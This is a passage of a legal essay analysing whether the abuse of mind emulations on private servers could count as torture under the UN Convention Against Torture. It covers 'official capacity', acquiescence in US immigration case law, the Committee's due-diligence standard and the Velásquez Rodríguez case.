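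Lord Reed thought the core idea of "official capacity" was acting on behalf of the state. Article 2 requires each state to take effective measures against torture in territory under its jurisdiction, which a government cannot do in territory that rebels hold. He also pointed out that Article 1 exempts pain caused by lawful sanctions, and asked how anyone could apply that exemption to rebels who had no lawful authority.

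### Whether total control amounts to government

A bold lawyer could try to extend these cases to an ordinary business such as the company in version B. No court seems to have considered the argument, which would go like this:

1. The operator sets the rules, movement, punishments and living conditions of a whole population.
2. Powers of that kind are governmental.
3. Anyone who exercises governmental powers over a population acts in an official capacity, with or without the state's permission.
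4. So the operator acts in an official capacity, and its staff commit torture if they deliberately inflict severe pain for a forbidden purpose.

This conclusion would help the lawyer because the state where the server stands would have to prevent and criminalise the abuse whether or not any official knew of it. If the technician went to another state that had joined the Convention, that state would have to extradite the technician or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

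An operator clearly has the power described in premise 1. It can decide whom an emulation meets, what it perceives and whether it runs at all, and no government has ever had that much control over its citizens. But the majority in *Reeves Taylor* distinguished control from government, and some operators could govern much more than others. One company might host a permanent virtual town, with a code of conduct, a tribunal for disputes and a tax on computing time. That company would be quite similar to the Hawiye clan. Another might start 10,000 emulations each morning, give them invoices to process and restore them from saved copies at night. It would control them completely but provide almost nothing that people expect from a government.

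The less an operator does for its emulations, the harder it is to say that it governs them, which is an ugly result. Likewise, a rebel militia that only robs villages is further from acting in an official capacity than one that runs the prisons. The lawyer could reply that confining and punishing people are governmental functions in themselves, and the judge in Zardad's case did give weight to prisons and arrests. But Zardad's faction acted as a police force for everyone in the area.

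Premise 2 is weaker. Parents decide where small children live, what they eat and how to punish them. A mining company may own the town its workers live in. Slaveholders controlled nearly every part of enslaved people's lives, yet most people would describe a plantation as private abuse that the state allowed and enforced, rather than as a government. Maddocks, in an article on security outsourcing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, discusses both "quintessentially governmental functions" and a "private person" test in connection with governmental authority. These lead to different conclusions here, because imprisoning people sounds like a government's job, but any private person can run software on their own computers.

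An operator does differ from a parent or an employer. Children grow up, employees go home, and both can appeal to authorities outside the parent's or employer's control, while an emulation might have no way out and nobody else to turn to. This makes the operator's power more frightening, but the Hawiye militia probably counted as official because it was doing a government's job in a government's place, not because of how much power it had.

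The Committee's treatment of domestic violence supports this reading. The Committee applies the Convention to a husband's violence because the authorities failed to intervene, and does not call him an official, however complete his control over his wife. The UK Supreme Court likewise understood the Committee to find the official character of private abuse in the state's consent or acquiescence, not in the abuser's own status. The judges reasoned that the public-official requirement would disappear if private abusers themselves counted as officials.

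The facts of *Elmi* and *Reeves Taylor* are a problem for premise 3. If *H.M.H.I.* is right, the argument fails wherever there is a functioning state. If the UK judges are right, the argument can succeed despite a functioning state, but only if the operator controls territory. A company that owns a data centre does not control territory in the relevant sense, because the police can search the building with a warrant and the company has to pay taxes. The lawyer might reply that the emulations' territory is the virtual world they live in, which the police have never entered. But the judges were thinking of places from which a government had withdrawn, and the computers that produce the virtual world are in a place that the government controls.

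Article 9 of the International Law Commission's articles attributes conduct to the state when people exercise governmental authority "in the absence or default of the official authorities", in circumstances that call for it. This could avoid the territorial problem, though the Commission meant it for rare events such as revolution, armed conflict and foreign occupation, when the regular authorities have collapsed or stopped working. A state that gave emulations no police, courts or schools would arguably be in default, and somebody would have to keep order among 10,000 people. But a government that functions normally and ignores one group of people, however badly it treats them, is not in the kind of situation the Commission had in mind.

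Lord Reed's point about impossible duties has no force against the lawyer's argument, since a government can send inspectors to a data centre far more easily than to a rebel stronghold. His other objections are stronger here than they were for the rebels. The company does not act for the state or claim public authority. He also argued that courts should read an unclear criminal statute narrowly, and a technician could fairly complain that they had no warning that a private job counted as public office.

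So the argument fails for an ordinary company in a country with a working government, but it could succeed where no government is in control. A company might build its data centre in such a region, employ its own armed guards, and become the only source of law and services for both the emulations and the people nearby. *Elmi* would then apply almost directly, at least if courts accepted the emulations as part of the population.

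A legislature could also bring an operator within the definition without meaning to. If the state found it too hard to police emulations on private servers, the legislature might pass a law making each operator responsible for registering its emulations, settling their disputes and punishing their offences. Under Article 5, the operator would then be exercising governmental authority whenever it used those powers, and the state would be responsible if a technician tortured an emulation while punishing it.

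## Acquiescence: what an official must know and fail to do

An ordinary server company has no public powers, so its technician commits torture under the Convention only if a public official instigates the abuse, consents to it or acquiesces in it. A detective instigates torture by having the technician hurt a copy of a suspect until it talks. An inspector consents by approving the company's plan to punish slow workers with pain. A police officer acquiesces if an employee reports the technician and the officer believes the report but does nothing.

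The police officer's case is the easiest form of version B of the server case. A real officer might doubt the story, make one phone call and give up, or think that software cannot feel pain. Or the employee might have told an official whose job has nothing to do with violence. The Convention does not define acquiescence, and lawyers disagree about all of these situations.

Most of the case law comes from US immigration courts. People who fear gangs, cartels or violent husbands often invoke Article 3, the rule against deporting anyone into danger of torture, when they cannot get asylum. According to Buatte (2021), US immigration judges decided more than 25,000 claims under the Convention in 2019. These judges have to predict whether an official abroad would acquiesce in torture that has not happened, whereas a court in the server case would usually look back at what officials had done.

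### The American definition

When President Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate in 1988, his administration proposed nineteen conditions, one of which defined acquiescence. As Bauer recounts, officials wanted a precise definition because the Convention requires states to prosecute people who take part in torture, and the US Constitution does not allow vaguely defined crimes. Under their definition, an official acquiesces by having "knowledge" of the activity beforehand and then breaching a legal responsibility to intervene.

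The next administration changed "knowledge" to "awareness" so that the definition would cover willful blindness, and an official with a duty to prevent abuse could not escape responsibility by refusing to look. The Senate accepted this wording in 1990, and the immigration regulations have included it since 1999. The definition is an "understanding", a statement of how the United States reads the treaty, so it does not bind other countries. But it is the most detailed definition in the sources, and each of its parts raises a different problem for emulations.

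The acquiescence of a single official, even a junior one, is enough. In *Tapia Madrigal v. Holder* (2013), a former Mexican soldier feared revenge from the Zetas drug cartel, and the immigration authorities denied his claim because Mexico's government was fighting the cartel. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back because local police and prison officers often worked for the cartels, and Article 1 requires the acquiescence of "a public official", not of the whole government. In version B, a single constable's silence could be enough, even if the interior minister has promised to protect emulations.

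It is harder to say what the official must know. Bauer reports that US courts generally require only that the official be aware that torture of the relevant kind goes on, not that he know of the particular victim. This makes sense when a judge is predicting whether someone will be tortured, because nobody can know about an attack that has not happened. It works less well for the server. If the police have heard that some operators abuse emulations, they do not know which data centre to search, and it seems a stretch to say they acquiesced in what one technician did on one night. But if they decided to ignore all such abuse, they would have acquiesced in the practice, and the technician's act would be part of it.

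The official must also know beforehand. Nobody in government knows about the technician's first assault, so no official can acquiesce in it. If the employee then goes to the police and the technician carries on, the police can acquiesce in the later assaults. Even a short delay by the police could be serious, because an emulation that ran a hundred times faster than a human brain would live through most of a year in three days. But if the technician stops before the employee reports anything, the American definition does not cover the case, however badly the police handle the report.

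Finally, the official must breach a legal responsibility to intervene. The definition does not identify the source of this responsibility, and Bauer found no court that had explained it. Bauer argues that this responsibility includes duties under international law, and notes that the US immigration service's chief lawyer took the same view in the 1990s. If only national law counted, a state could protect itself by giving its officials fewer duties.

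### From willful acceptance to willful blindness

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of US immigration judges, first interpreted the definition in *Matter of S-V-* (2000). A man facing deportation to Colombia feared that guerrillas would kidnap him and hold him in inhuman conditions. The Board quoted the Senate's definition and then relied on a dictionary that defined acquiescence as "silent or passive assent". It concluded that officials had to be "willfully accepting" of the torture. The man lost because Colombia was fighting the guerrillas, though unsuccessfully. Attorney General John Ashcroft endorsed this test in 2002.

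The international lawyers Maxime Tardu and Nigel Rodley also read "acquiescence" narrowly, as tolerating private violence or colluding in it. The text of the Convention gives this reading decent support. The word follows "instigation" and "consent", which are both deliberate, so it would be odd for it to cover mere carelessness. Article 4 also requires states to punish complicity in torture, and "complicity" seems a harsh label for an official who was only slow or incompetent.

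The legal writer Patricia Freshwater, whom Bauer cites, objected that the Board's test made "acquiescence" redundant, because an official who willfully accepts torture has already consented to it. Her objection is weaker against Tardu and Rodley, since people often tolerate things they have not agreed to.

Federal appeals courts soon rejected the Board's test. The applicant in *Zheng v. Ashcroft* (2003) had testified in an American court against the smugglers who brought him from China. He feared they would torture and kill him if he went back, and he had evidence that they bribed local officials. The Board decided that this did not show willful acceptance. The Ninth Circuit held that the Senate had required only awareness, and that the Board should have asked whether officials would turn a blind eye.

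*Khouzam v. Ashcroft* (2004) concerned a man Egyptian authorities suspected of murder. The Board accepted that the police would abuse him severely, but treated the abuse as private conduct by rogue officers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, doubted that the officers would be acting privately and thought it would make no difference if they were. Egyptian police routinely tortured suspects to get confessions, so their superiors either knew of the torture or were willfully blind to it, and they breached their duty to stop it.

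The Third Circuit followed *Zheng* in *Silva-Rengifo v. Attorney General* (2007). The applicant feared criminal groups in Colombia, and the court told the Board to consider evidence that the government failed to prosecute such groups and colluded with some of them. Nearly all the other appeals courts came to agree that acquiescence includes willful blindness, and by 2017 the Board had written the same.

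Willful blindness comes from criminal law. In the classic example, a known drug dealer pays someone to drive a car, and the driver deliberately doesn't ask what is in the trunk. The US Supreme Court has held that recklessness and negligence are not enough, and that the person must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing.

### Officials who do something, but not enough

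Bauer thinks the appeals courts replaced one mistake with another. The Senate's definition has two requirements, awareness and a breach of duty, and willful blindness was meant only as another way to prove awareness. Most courts use willful blindness as the test for both. But an official who knows about the torture and makes only a feeble attempt to stop it has probably breached a duty without being willfully blind.

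In *Fuentes-Erazo v. Sessions* (2017), for example, a Honduran woman feared that her former partner would kill her. The court accepted that domestic violence was widespread in Honduras, that abusers commonly went unpunished and that the institutions meant to help victims were largely ineffective. It still upheld the Board's finding that the government did not acquiesce. A Guatemalan woman also lost an earlier case. She had reported death threats from a gang, and the police sent extra patrols to her neighbourhood for a while but did nothing more.

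From 2014 to 2018, immigration judges granted about 5 percent of the applications under the Convention that they decided on the merits. Bauer considers the requirement of an official's involvement the biggest obstacle for people who fear private torturers. But claims also failed for other reasons, such as a judge's disbelief or a low risk of harm, so the figure does not show how many people lost because of the willful-blindness standard.

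The Board of Immigration Appeals has since become stricter. In *Matter of M-S-I-* (2025), a Nepali man feared members of a Maoist party who he said had assaulted him. He had not gone to the police, because his attackers had threatened him and his own party's leaders had told him it would be useless. The Board said that officials could not have acquiesced in attacks he never reported, and that general evidence of police corruption did not show what would happen to him. It also wrote that acquiescence requires officials to be willfully blind *and* to breach their duty, the reading that Bauer criticises.

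*Matter of H-L-S-M-* (2026) is even closer to Bauer's complaint. According to the Board's summary in *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025*, IPTP's table of US immigration precedents, a man who feared gangs in Mexico and Guatemala could not show acquiescence because parts of the government had acted against criminal organisations, "even if such efforts have not been effective".

Some appeals judges still take the opposite view. Casemine's *Government Acquiescence to Prison Gang Torture Under CAT* discusses *B.G.S. v. Bondi* (2025), a case about a man with tattoos who would probably be sent to a gang-dominated prison in Guatemala. The Second Circuit faulted the immigration authorities for treating this as an overcrowding problem and never asking whether prison officials would knowingly let the gangs torture him.

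The text of the regulation in eCFR's *Implementation of the Convention Against Torture*, the US government's online edition, is misleading. It includes a stricter definition of acquiescence that the first Trump administration added in December 2020. Under that definition, an official who was mistaken, reckless or negligent about the truth is not willfully blind. The official must also have had a duty to prevent the activity, and an official who could not intervene, or who tried and failed, has not breached that duty.

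But a federal judge blocked these changes in January 2021, three days before they were due to take effect. The government ratified them in October 2025, but CGRS's *Pangea Legal Services v. DHS*, a page by lawyers for the challengers, explains that the government still cannot apply them while the injunction lasts. The Board of Immigration Appeals seems to accept this, since its *Matter of H-L-S-M-* (2026) cites the 2020 edition of the torture definition alongside the 2026 edition of a neighbouring rule. The 2020 changes still show how a government might narrow the meaning of "acquiescence".

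### The destruction of a Roma settlement

The Committee Against Torture has been much less willing to excuse weak police work. The leading example is *Hajrizi Dzemajl et al. v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2002), better known as *Dzemajl v. Yugoslavia*, a complaint brought by sixty-five Roma. Yugoslavia did not respond on the merits, so the Committee relied on the complainants' account.

On the evening of 14 April 1995, police in the Montenegrin town of Danilovgrad received a report that two Romani minors had raped a local girl. Around midnight they detained the young men of the Bozova Glavica settlement. About 200 people gathered outside the police station, demanded that the town expel all Roma, and threatened to burn down their houses. Before dawn the police released everyone except the two minors, who had confessed under duress. The police warned the released men that their neighbours might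 lynch them, and told people in the settlement to leave because nobody could protect them. Most fled, but a few stayed to guard their homes and animals and hid in a cellar when the first attackers arrived.

That afternoon a crowd of at least several hundred destroyed the settlement with stones, petrol bombs and explosives. The police at the scene moved their car to a safe distance and reported to their superior. They made a weak attempt to calm some of the attackers until the municipal assembly could decide whether to evict the Roma. They also kept the fire from spreading to nearby buildings, which belonged to non-Roma. A public utility company cleared the rubble within days.

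The investigation was no better. Police questioned twenty people, but prosecutors charged only one of them over the attack. According to a police memorandum, he had admitted throwing burning foam rubber into two huts. Witnesses then told the investigating magistrate that they could not identify anybody, and one police officer contradicted his own written report. The prosecutor dropped the charges in January 1996 for lack of evidence. The court closed the investigation the next month without notifying the victims, who therefore could not take over the prosecution.

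The Committee found that the police had known of the immediate danger, had been present, and had taken no "appropriate steps" to protect the residents. It treated this as acquiescence. However, it found a breach of Article 16, on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, rather than torture under Article 1. It did not explain why, but it probably judged that the suffering was not severe enough to be torture. Two members, Fernando Mariño and Alejandro González Poblete, wrote separately that it was severe enough, and nobody disputed the role of the police. Since the two articles describe the official's role in the same words, the Committee's finding on acquiescence should apply to torture as well.

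The finding under Article 16 was still valuable to the victims. The Committee also found breaches of the duties to investigate and to examine complaints. Article 14, on compensation, covers only torture, but the Committee held that Article 16 itself obliges a state to compensate people it failed to protect. The same reasoning might help an emulation that could not prove severe pain.

The police in Danilovgrad warned the residents, patrolled the empty settlement, called their superior and spoke to the crowd. An American court that took any action to rule out willful blindness could well have found no acquiescence. The Committee considered whether these steps were adequate, which is a more sensible way to judge officers who knew exactly what was going to happen.

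In *Mr. Besim Osmani v. Republic of Serbia* (2009), the Committee against Torture considered an attack by unidentified men. In June 2000 municipal officials and about ten uniformed policemen came to demolish a Roma settlement in Belgrade. Five or six men in plain clothes then arrived in a van with police number plates and began hitting residents. One of them struck Osmani while he was holding his four-year-old son. The uniformed officers joined in with racist abuse, and later none of them could remember who the other men were. Osmani could not name his attackers, so he could not prosecute or sue them. The Committee found a breach of Article 16. Acquiescence is useful in such a case because officers who watch a beating and let it continue are responsible for their own inaction, whoever the attackers are.

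### Version B under each reading

Suppose the state's criminal law covers what the technician does to the emulation, so the police have an offence to investigate. The readings of acquiescence mostly give the same result if the officers believe the employee and do nothing, but different results if the officers call the company, hear a denial and close the file.

| Reading of acquiescence | Police believe the report and ignore it | Police ring the company and accept its denial |
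|---|---|---|
| Willful acceptance (*S-V-*) | Doubtful, unless something shows that they accept the abuse | No |
| Toleration or collusion (Tardu and Rodley) | Yes | Probably not |
| Willful blindness, as most US courts apply it | Yes | Probably not, because they did something |
| Awareness and breach of duty (*Khouzam*) | Yes | Yes, if the law required a proper investigation |
| No appropriate steps (*Dzemajl*) | Yes | Probably |

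The last answer in the table is only "probably" because the Danilovgrad police could see the crime happening, while an officer with one employee's word about events inside a computer has less evidence. Phoning the company might be a reasonable first step, but it would not be enough, since the company has the most to hide. On the due-diligence reading, which the Committee has adopted in general terms, doing nothing more could count as acquiescence even without any sign that the officer sympathised with the technician.

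A more difficult case is an officer who believes everything said about the technician but still thinks that nobody was hurt, even though the server case assumes that the emulation suffers. Awareness of "activity constituting torture" seems to include awareness of severe pain, and an officer who sincerely thinks that software feels nothing lacks that awareness. This defence hardly ever arises with human victims, because officers know that a beating hurts, but it might be the usual one with emulations.

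How far the defence works should depend on the state's law. If the legislature has made it a crime to hurt an emulation, it has settled for the purposes of police work whether emulations can suffer, and an officer cannot reopen the question. An officer who suspects that the emulation suffers but refuses to read an expert's report on the subject may well also count as willfully blind. If the legislature has not settled the question and experts disagree, an officer who sincerely doubts that emulations can suffer is merely mistaken, and neither Tardu and Rodley's reading nor willful blindness covers honest mistakes.

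### Telling a regulator or an engineer

The employee might go to the data-protection regulator instead of the police, since a person who works with computers might think of it first. The regulator's staff are public officials and may have the power to inspect the company's systems. Because an emulation's mind consists of information about a person, the regulator may be well placed to help. But a duty to enforce privacy rules does not obviously include a duty to prevent violence.

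The regulator would not have acquiesced under the blocked 2020 rule, because preventing torture is not part of the job. *Khouzam* leaves the answer open, since the court never explained where an official's duty comes from. If Bauer is right that international law is one source, the regulator can't just set the report aside, because Article 2 of the Convention obliges the state to take effective measures to prevent torture and does not assign them to particular departments. A fair reading would require the regulator to use any relevant powers and pass the report on to someone who can stop the abuse, but would not give every civil servant the duties of a police officer. A regulator who does this has not acquiesced, though the police may have if they then do nothing.

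The case for acquiescence is weaker when the person who knows is an engineer on the state's payroll. Suppose a public electricity company sends an engineer to repair the cooling system, and the engineer sees on a technician's screen what is happening to the emulation. The engineer works for the state but has no authority over the server company, and it is doubtful whether "public official" covers everyone who draws a public salary. Even if it does, the engineer probably has no legal responsibility to intervene. Some states might require public employees to report serious crimes. Silence would then breach a duty, but reporting would stop the technician only indirectly.

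The case is weaker still if the engineer hears the story from a friend at dinner. Buatte notes that US appeals courts disagree about whether the Convention has an implied exception for "rogue officers", whose abuse is arguably private. There is a similar doubt about whether knowledge an official gains privately counts as the state's. If everything a public employee heard counted, a government with a million employees would be aware of almost everything, and the requirement would mean very little.

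### Encryption

An operator may encrypt its machines so thoroughly that nobody outside the company can tell what they are running. In version B the police still know, because the employee has told them, so the encryption affects only what they can do about it.

American cases conflict on whether powerless officials acquiesce. In *S-V-*, the Board held that officials who know about torture but cannot stop it do not acquiesce, and the 2020 rule would have written this into the definition. The Third Circuit took a different view in a case about a Colombian woman whom guerrillas had kidnapped and threatened. The police and army told her they could do nothing for her. The court reasoned that this amounted to saying they would not try, which could support a finding of willful blindness.

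The Third Circuit's approach fits the server better. Police who have a witness and the name of a suspect can usually still investigate when the server is encrypted. They can question the technician, take a statement from the employee and ask a judge to order the company to hand over its keys. If they try all this and the company destroys the keys, they have failed without acquiescing, but an officer who closes the file on reading that the server is encrypted has made no such attempt.

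Without the employee, the police would know nothing, and the operator's secrecy would not make them willfully blind, because officials must themselves avoid finding out. Allowing companies to encrypt their data does not count as avoidance, since banks and hospitals need encryption too. But a regulator would be in much the same position as the driver who never asks about the trunk if it had received several credible warnings about the company and then agreed to an inspection system that kept its own staff from seeing what ran on the machines.

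In most cases officials would have no evidence of abuse to ignore. On the American definition, an operator that encrypts everything and employs nobody who might talk can keep its abuse outside Article 1, because officials would genuinely not know about it. The European Court of Human Rights also considers what the authorities *ought* to have known, which gives a victim's lawyer more room to argue.

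## Due diligence in General Comment No. 2

In paragraph 18 of General Comment No. 2, the UN Committee against Torture sets a lower threshold for acquiescence than the American definition. If officials have good reason to suspect private torture and do not make a reasonable effort to deal with it, the Committee counts this as acquiescence.

If that is right, version B of the server case is fairly easy to decide even when the police take some action, such as phoning the company and accepting its denial. But paragraph 18 goes further than the case law behind it, and at least one important government rejects the kind of duty it describes.

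### Paragraph 18 clause by clause

The paragraph applies to what is known by "State authorities or others acting in official capacity or under colour of law", which includes private contractors with a public function. Suppose the prison company in version A rents its computers from another firm, and one of the prison company's managers learns that the firm's staff torment inmates. The manager is acting in an official capacity, so the state may be responsible if she keeps quiet, even if no civil servant hears about it. In version B the company has no public role, so what its executives know doesn't matter until somebody tells an official.

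The due diligence standard applies only when officials "know or have reasonable grounds to believe" that private actors are committing torture or ill-treatment. A detective who carelessly disregards a credible witness statement on his desk has such grounds, even though he is not willfully blind. The Committee's wording falls between the penal lawyers' draft, which required knowledge or reasonable belief, and the American proposal of "should have" known. An official need not believe that the abuse is happening, but must have evidence of it. A regulator who could have found evidence by inspecting a data centre, but never did, does not clearly meet this test.

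The phrase also closely matches the threshold for an investigation under Article 12, so evidence that obliges the police to investigate is probably enough to put the state at risk of acquiescing.

Once officials have such grounds, they must exercise due diligence to "prevent, investigate, prosecute and punish". The last three duties make sense only after the event, which matters if the technician has already stopped when the employee goes to the police. Under the American definition, the police cannot acquiesce in an assault that is over, but under paragraph 18 they probably can, by shelving the report. A small doubt remains because the Committee refers to acts that "are being committed". Its next sentence restates the duties as intervening to stop the abuse, sanctioning it and providing remedies, so a state that jails the technician but provides the victim no remedy may also fall short.

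Views differ on how much effort due diligence requires. Gaer, the Committee's vice-chair when she wrote about the comment in 2012, points out that Article 2 calls for "effective" measures. She concludes that the Committee will judge states by their results, not their aspirations. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board took a milder view in guidelines from 2002, which Bauer describes. The guidelines link acquiescence to the same duties, but add that a state has not necessarily acquiesced if it opposed the torture and tried in good faith to prevent it.

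The Canadian view is closer to the ordinary meaning of diligence, since people can be diligent and still fail. Paragraph 4 of the comment can partly reconcile the two views. There, the Committee Against Torture says that states must revise measures that don't work or adopt better ones. A police force could then be excused for one failed raid on a data centre, but not for repeating it the same way every year.

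If officials do too little, the state bears responsibility, and the officials "should be considered as authors, complicit or otherwise responsible". Under Article 4's rule on complicity, a sergeant who neglected a file could in theory face prosecution as an accomplice to torture. "Otherwise responsible" could cover something milder, such as dismissal. Most criminal courts would probably require more than carelessness to convict anyone of torture, but the state's responsibility doesn't depend on a conviction.

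The Committee reasons that a state's failure to act lets private abusers carry on with impunity, so its inaction "provides a form of encouragement and/or de facto permission". This is persuasive when the neglect forms a pattern. If the police never follow up reports about emulations, operators will learn that they can do as they like. The argument is less persuasive for a single case. If an officer closes one file and the technician never hears of it, nobody has encouraged him, and it is odd to say he has permission when he doesn't know about it. The Committee's examples are rape, domestic violence, female genital mutilation and trafficking, which the authorities in many countries have neglected for so long that abusers can rely on their inaction.

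### The kidnapping of Manfredo Velásquez

The due-diligence standard comes from *Velásquez Rodríguez v Honduras* (1988), the first case the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided on its merits. The court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984. Armed men in civilian clothes seized them, often in broad daylight, and used vehicles with tinted windows and false number plates or none. On 12 September 1981, several such men took Manfredo Velásquez, a politically active student, from a car park in central Tegucigalpa. He was still missing nearly seven years later. Two criminal complaints had achieved nothing, nor had three petitions for habeas corpus, which asks a judge to examine whether a detention is lawful.

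The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible even when the abuser is a private person or unidentified. In the passage Bauer quotes, the judges say this is "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence". A state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations. When a violation occurs, the state must investigate seriously with the means it has, identify and punish the people responsible, and ensure that the victim gets compensation. Honduras had failed because its police had not seriously investigated and its judges had not acted on the petitions. The court ordered it to compensate Velásquez's next of kin.

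Lawyers often cite the case on private abuse, but the court's remarks about private persons concerned what would have followed on different facts. It had already found that people connected with the armed forces, or under their direction, carried out the kidnapping. This weakness matters less now because other bodies have adopted the principle, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2006 and the European Court of Human Rights in *Opuz v Turkey* (2009), a domestic-violence case.

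The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' approach to evidence could be just as useful to an emulation. The court accepted circumstantial evidence because kidnappers try to destroy all trace of what they have done. It also held that a state cannot rely on gaps in the complainant's evidence if nobody could have filled them without the state's cooperation. Police with a warrant can get the logs of the server an emulation runs on, which the emulation cannot get itself. A government that never asked for those logs would therefore have weak grounds for objecting that the emulation had not produced them.

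The judges also considered prolonged isolation and loss of communication cruel and inhuman in themselves. An operator that ran an emulation alone for what the emulation experienced as a year might be inflicting such treatment even without causing any other pain.

### From a breach of duty to an element of torture

Honduras was responsible for its own omission, and the court did not have to decide whether that omission changed the legal character of the kidnapping. The American Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture without mentioning officials, and it obliges states to "ensure" the rights it grants. As Bauer acknowledges, the UN Convention defines torture more narrowly and contains no such general obligation. In paragraph 18, the Committee therefore treats officials' neglect of a report both as a breach of the state's duty and as the acquiescence that makes the abuse torture under Article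 1.

The UN's special rapporteurs on torture had already helped to develop the due diligence standard. In 1986 Peter Kooijmans wrote that a "passive attitude" by the authorities towards practices such as sexual mutilation could count as acquiescence. Nigel Rodley, a later rapporteur, argued in 2001 that officials who lack "due prevention and diligence" encourage private attacks on minorities. Rodley was not consistent about the standard, since his narrower reading of acquiescence as collusion dates from the following year.

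An assault that the police mishandled is a matter for national law, but if the technician's abuse counts as torture, he can face extradition or prosecution in any other state that has joined the Convention. On the Committee's approach, whether it counts as torture can depend on what a police officer did with a report that the technician never heard about. A court would struggle to justify treating his offence as more serious for that reason. Paragraph 18 makes better sense as a rule about what states owe to victims than as a rule about the technician's guilt.

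### The circularity objection

Using the omission twice also makes the argument look circular, as Bauer recognises:

1. Under Article 2, a state must take effective measures to prevent acts of torture.
2. Under Article 1, private abuse is torture only if an official at least acquiesces in it.
3. Under paragraph 18, officials acquiesce if they fail to exercise due diligence to prevent the abuse or respond to it.
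4. So a state must prevent private abuse that counts as torture only if its officials fail to deal with it properly.

Suppose the police in version B do everything they reasonably can and the technician still escapes punishment. No official has acquiesced, so his act was not torture, and Article 2 never required the police to do anything. If they ignore the report instead, the act becomes torture, and the state has breached a duty that arose only because the police ignored the report.

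Gaer takes Article 2 to mean that a state must ensure that its officials do not acquiesce in torture by private people. This reading is awkward but not contradictory, because a state can comply either by preventing private torture or by ensuring that officials with reason to suspect it respond adequately.

The more serious difficulty is where the standard of diligence comes from. Officials fall short only if some rule sets how much they should have done, and Article 2 can't set it if the article applies only after they have fallen short. This hardly matters with human victims, because police forces already have a duty to investigate assaults. But a state might have no law about hurting emulations, and then its police may have no such duty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as the Human Rights Committee reads it, could supply the duty, but only if emulations have rights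 under it.

Bauer avoids the circle by reading "acts of torture" as the conduct alone, whether or not an official is involved. He cites the drafting history and the articles on deportation and on evidence obtained by torture, which use "torture" rather than "acts of torture". He also cites Nils Melzer, who as special rapporteur distinguished a substantive part of Article 1, which describes the conduct, from an attributive part, which determines when the state is responsible for it. On this reading, the state has a duty to prevent the technician's conduct from the start, and officials who neglect that duty acquiesce in it.

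The UN Committee against Torture's wording is compatible with both Bauer's reading and Gaer's. In paragraph 18, the Committee describes private actors as committing "acts of torture" before any official has failed to respond, which fits Bauer's reading. In paragraph 17, it describes the state's obligation as preventing officials from committing or acquiescing in "acts of torture as defined in the Convention", which is closer to Gaer's.

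According to Bauer, Gaeta's *When is the involvement of state officials a requirement* (2008) would limit the duty to criminalise to torture with official involvement. The comment gives this view some support. The Committee Against Torture requires national definitions to contain the elements of Article 1 "at a minimum", and it welcomes broader definitions without requiring them. A guide to anti-torture laws by the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) likewise lists including private actors as something states "may consider", separate from what the Convention requires.

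Gaeta also supervised Victoria Priori's doctoral thesis, which Priori discusses in *The privatisation of torture under the UN convention against Torture* (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2025). Priori thinks that private violence may fall outside the Convention if nobody involved is an official or acts in an official capacity. But she interprets "official capacity" broadly, to include members of non-state groups that perform public functions or provide public goods for which the state is typically responsible, whether or not the groups control territory. An operator that ran courts and schools for its emulations might qualify, even though the police could search its building at any time.

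Bauer doesn't fully address a problem with his reading. If the duties to prevent, criminalise, investigate and redress all applied even when no official was involved, the public-official requirement that the delegates argued over would make little difference except to deportation and evidence. Article 2 would also be much broader than Article 16, where the duty to prevent lesser ill-treatment expressly depends on an official's involvement. Gaer's narrower reading fits the text better. Both readings lead to the same result in version B, because the police know about the technician. They differ when an operator's abuse is completely hidden, because only Bauer's reading would already require the state to prevent it.

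### Whether states must accept the Committee's reading

Lawyers infer the Committee's power to issue general comments from its powers to review states' reports, conduct investigations and consider complaints. In a 2008 case cited by Bauer, a federal court in Pennsylvania took the common position that the Committee's pronouncements are not binding but can give "significant guidance".

Bauer himself claims more, arguing that the Committee's reading of acquiescence is evidence of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about the treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of such practice. His reason is that the Committee acts on behalf of all the member states, which elect its ten experts.

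Electing the Committee's members does not seem to commit states to General Comment No. 2, because the experts are independent and a government that votes for one has not agreed to everything the Committee later writes. Practice that establishes agreement has to come from the states themselves. Canada's guidelines are an example of such practice, but they come from only one country, and another state's open objection counts against agreement.

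The United States made such an objection about the Covenant in 2014, when the Human Rights Committee was drafting a general comment on the right to liberty and security. Its *Observations of the United States of America* (2014) said that states should consider the committee's views carefully, but that those views are "neither primary nor authoritative sources of law". The government accepted responsibility for private companies that a state authorises to arrest or detain people, which would cover version A. But it rejected any general duty to prevent, regulate or punish what private people do without governmental authority.

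In its observations, the US government mainly argued that when states want a treaty to cover private conduct, they say so in the text. The convention on discrimination against women expressly applies to discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise", and the treaties on racial discrimination and disability have similar clauses. Two regional treaties on violence against women expressly require due diligence. The Covenant has no such general language, although the US government accepted that it does oblige states to prohibit slavery. The observations also mention a 1948 vote in a UN General Assembly committee that was debating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Soviet Union cited lynchings in the American South and proposed that states should protect everyone against criminal attacks. The committee rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 10, with 9 abstentions.

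The argument is weaker against paragraph 18, because the Convention Against Torture does mention how officials respond to other people's violence. The United States itself proposed the word "acquiescence" to give officials a duty to act. The argument is stronger against Bauer's reading of "acts of torture". The drafters did not copy the clause from the 1965 racial-discrimination treaty, as they could have done if they had wanted states to prevent torture by anyone at all.

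The value of paragraph 18 to an emulation would depend heavily on where its lawyer could use it. The Committee would presumably follow its own comment in deciding a complaint, and a Canadian tribunal would be receptive to it. The United States has not accepted the complaints procedure, so an emulation on an American server could not complain to the Committee, and American courts would be free to apply a willful blindness standard instead of due diligence.

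### *Njamba* and later practice

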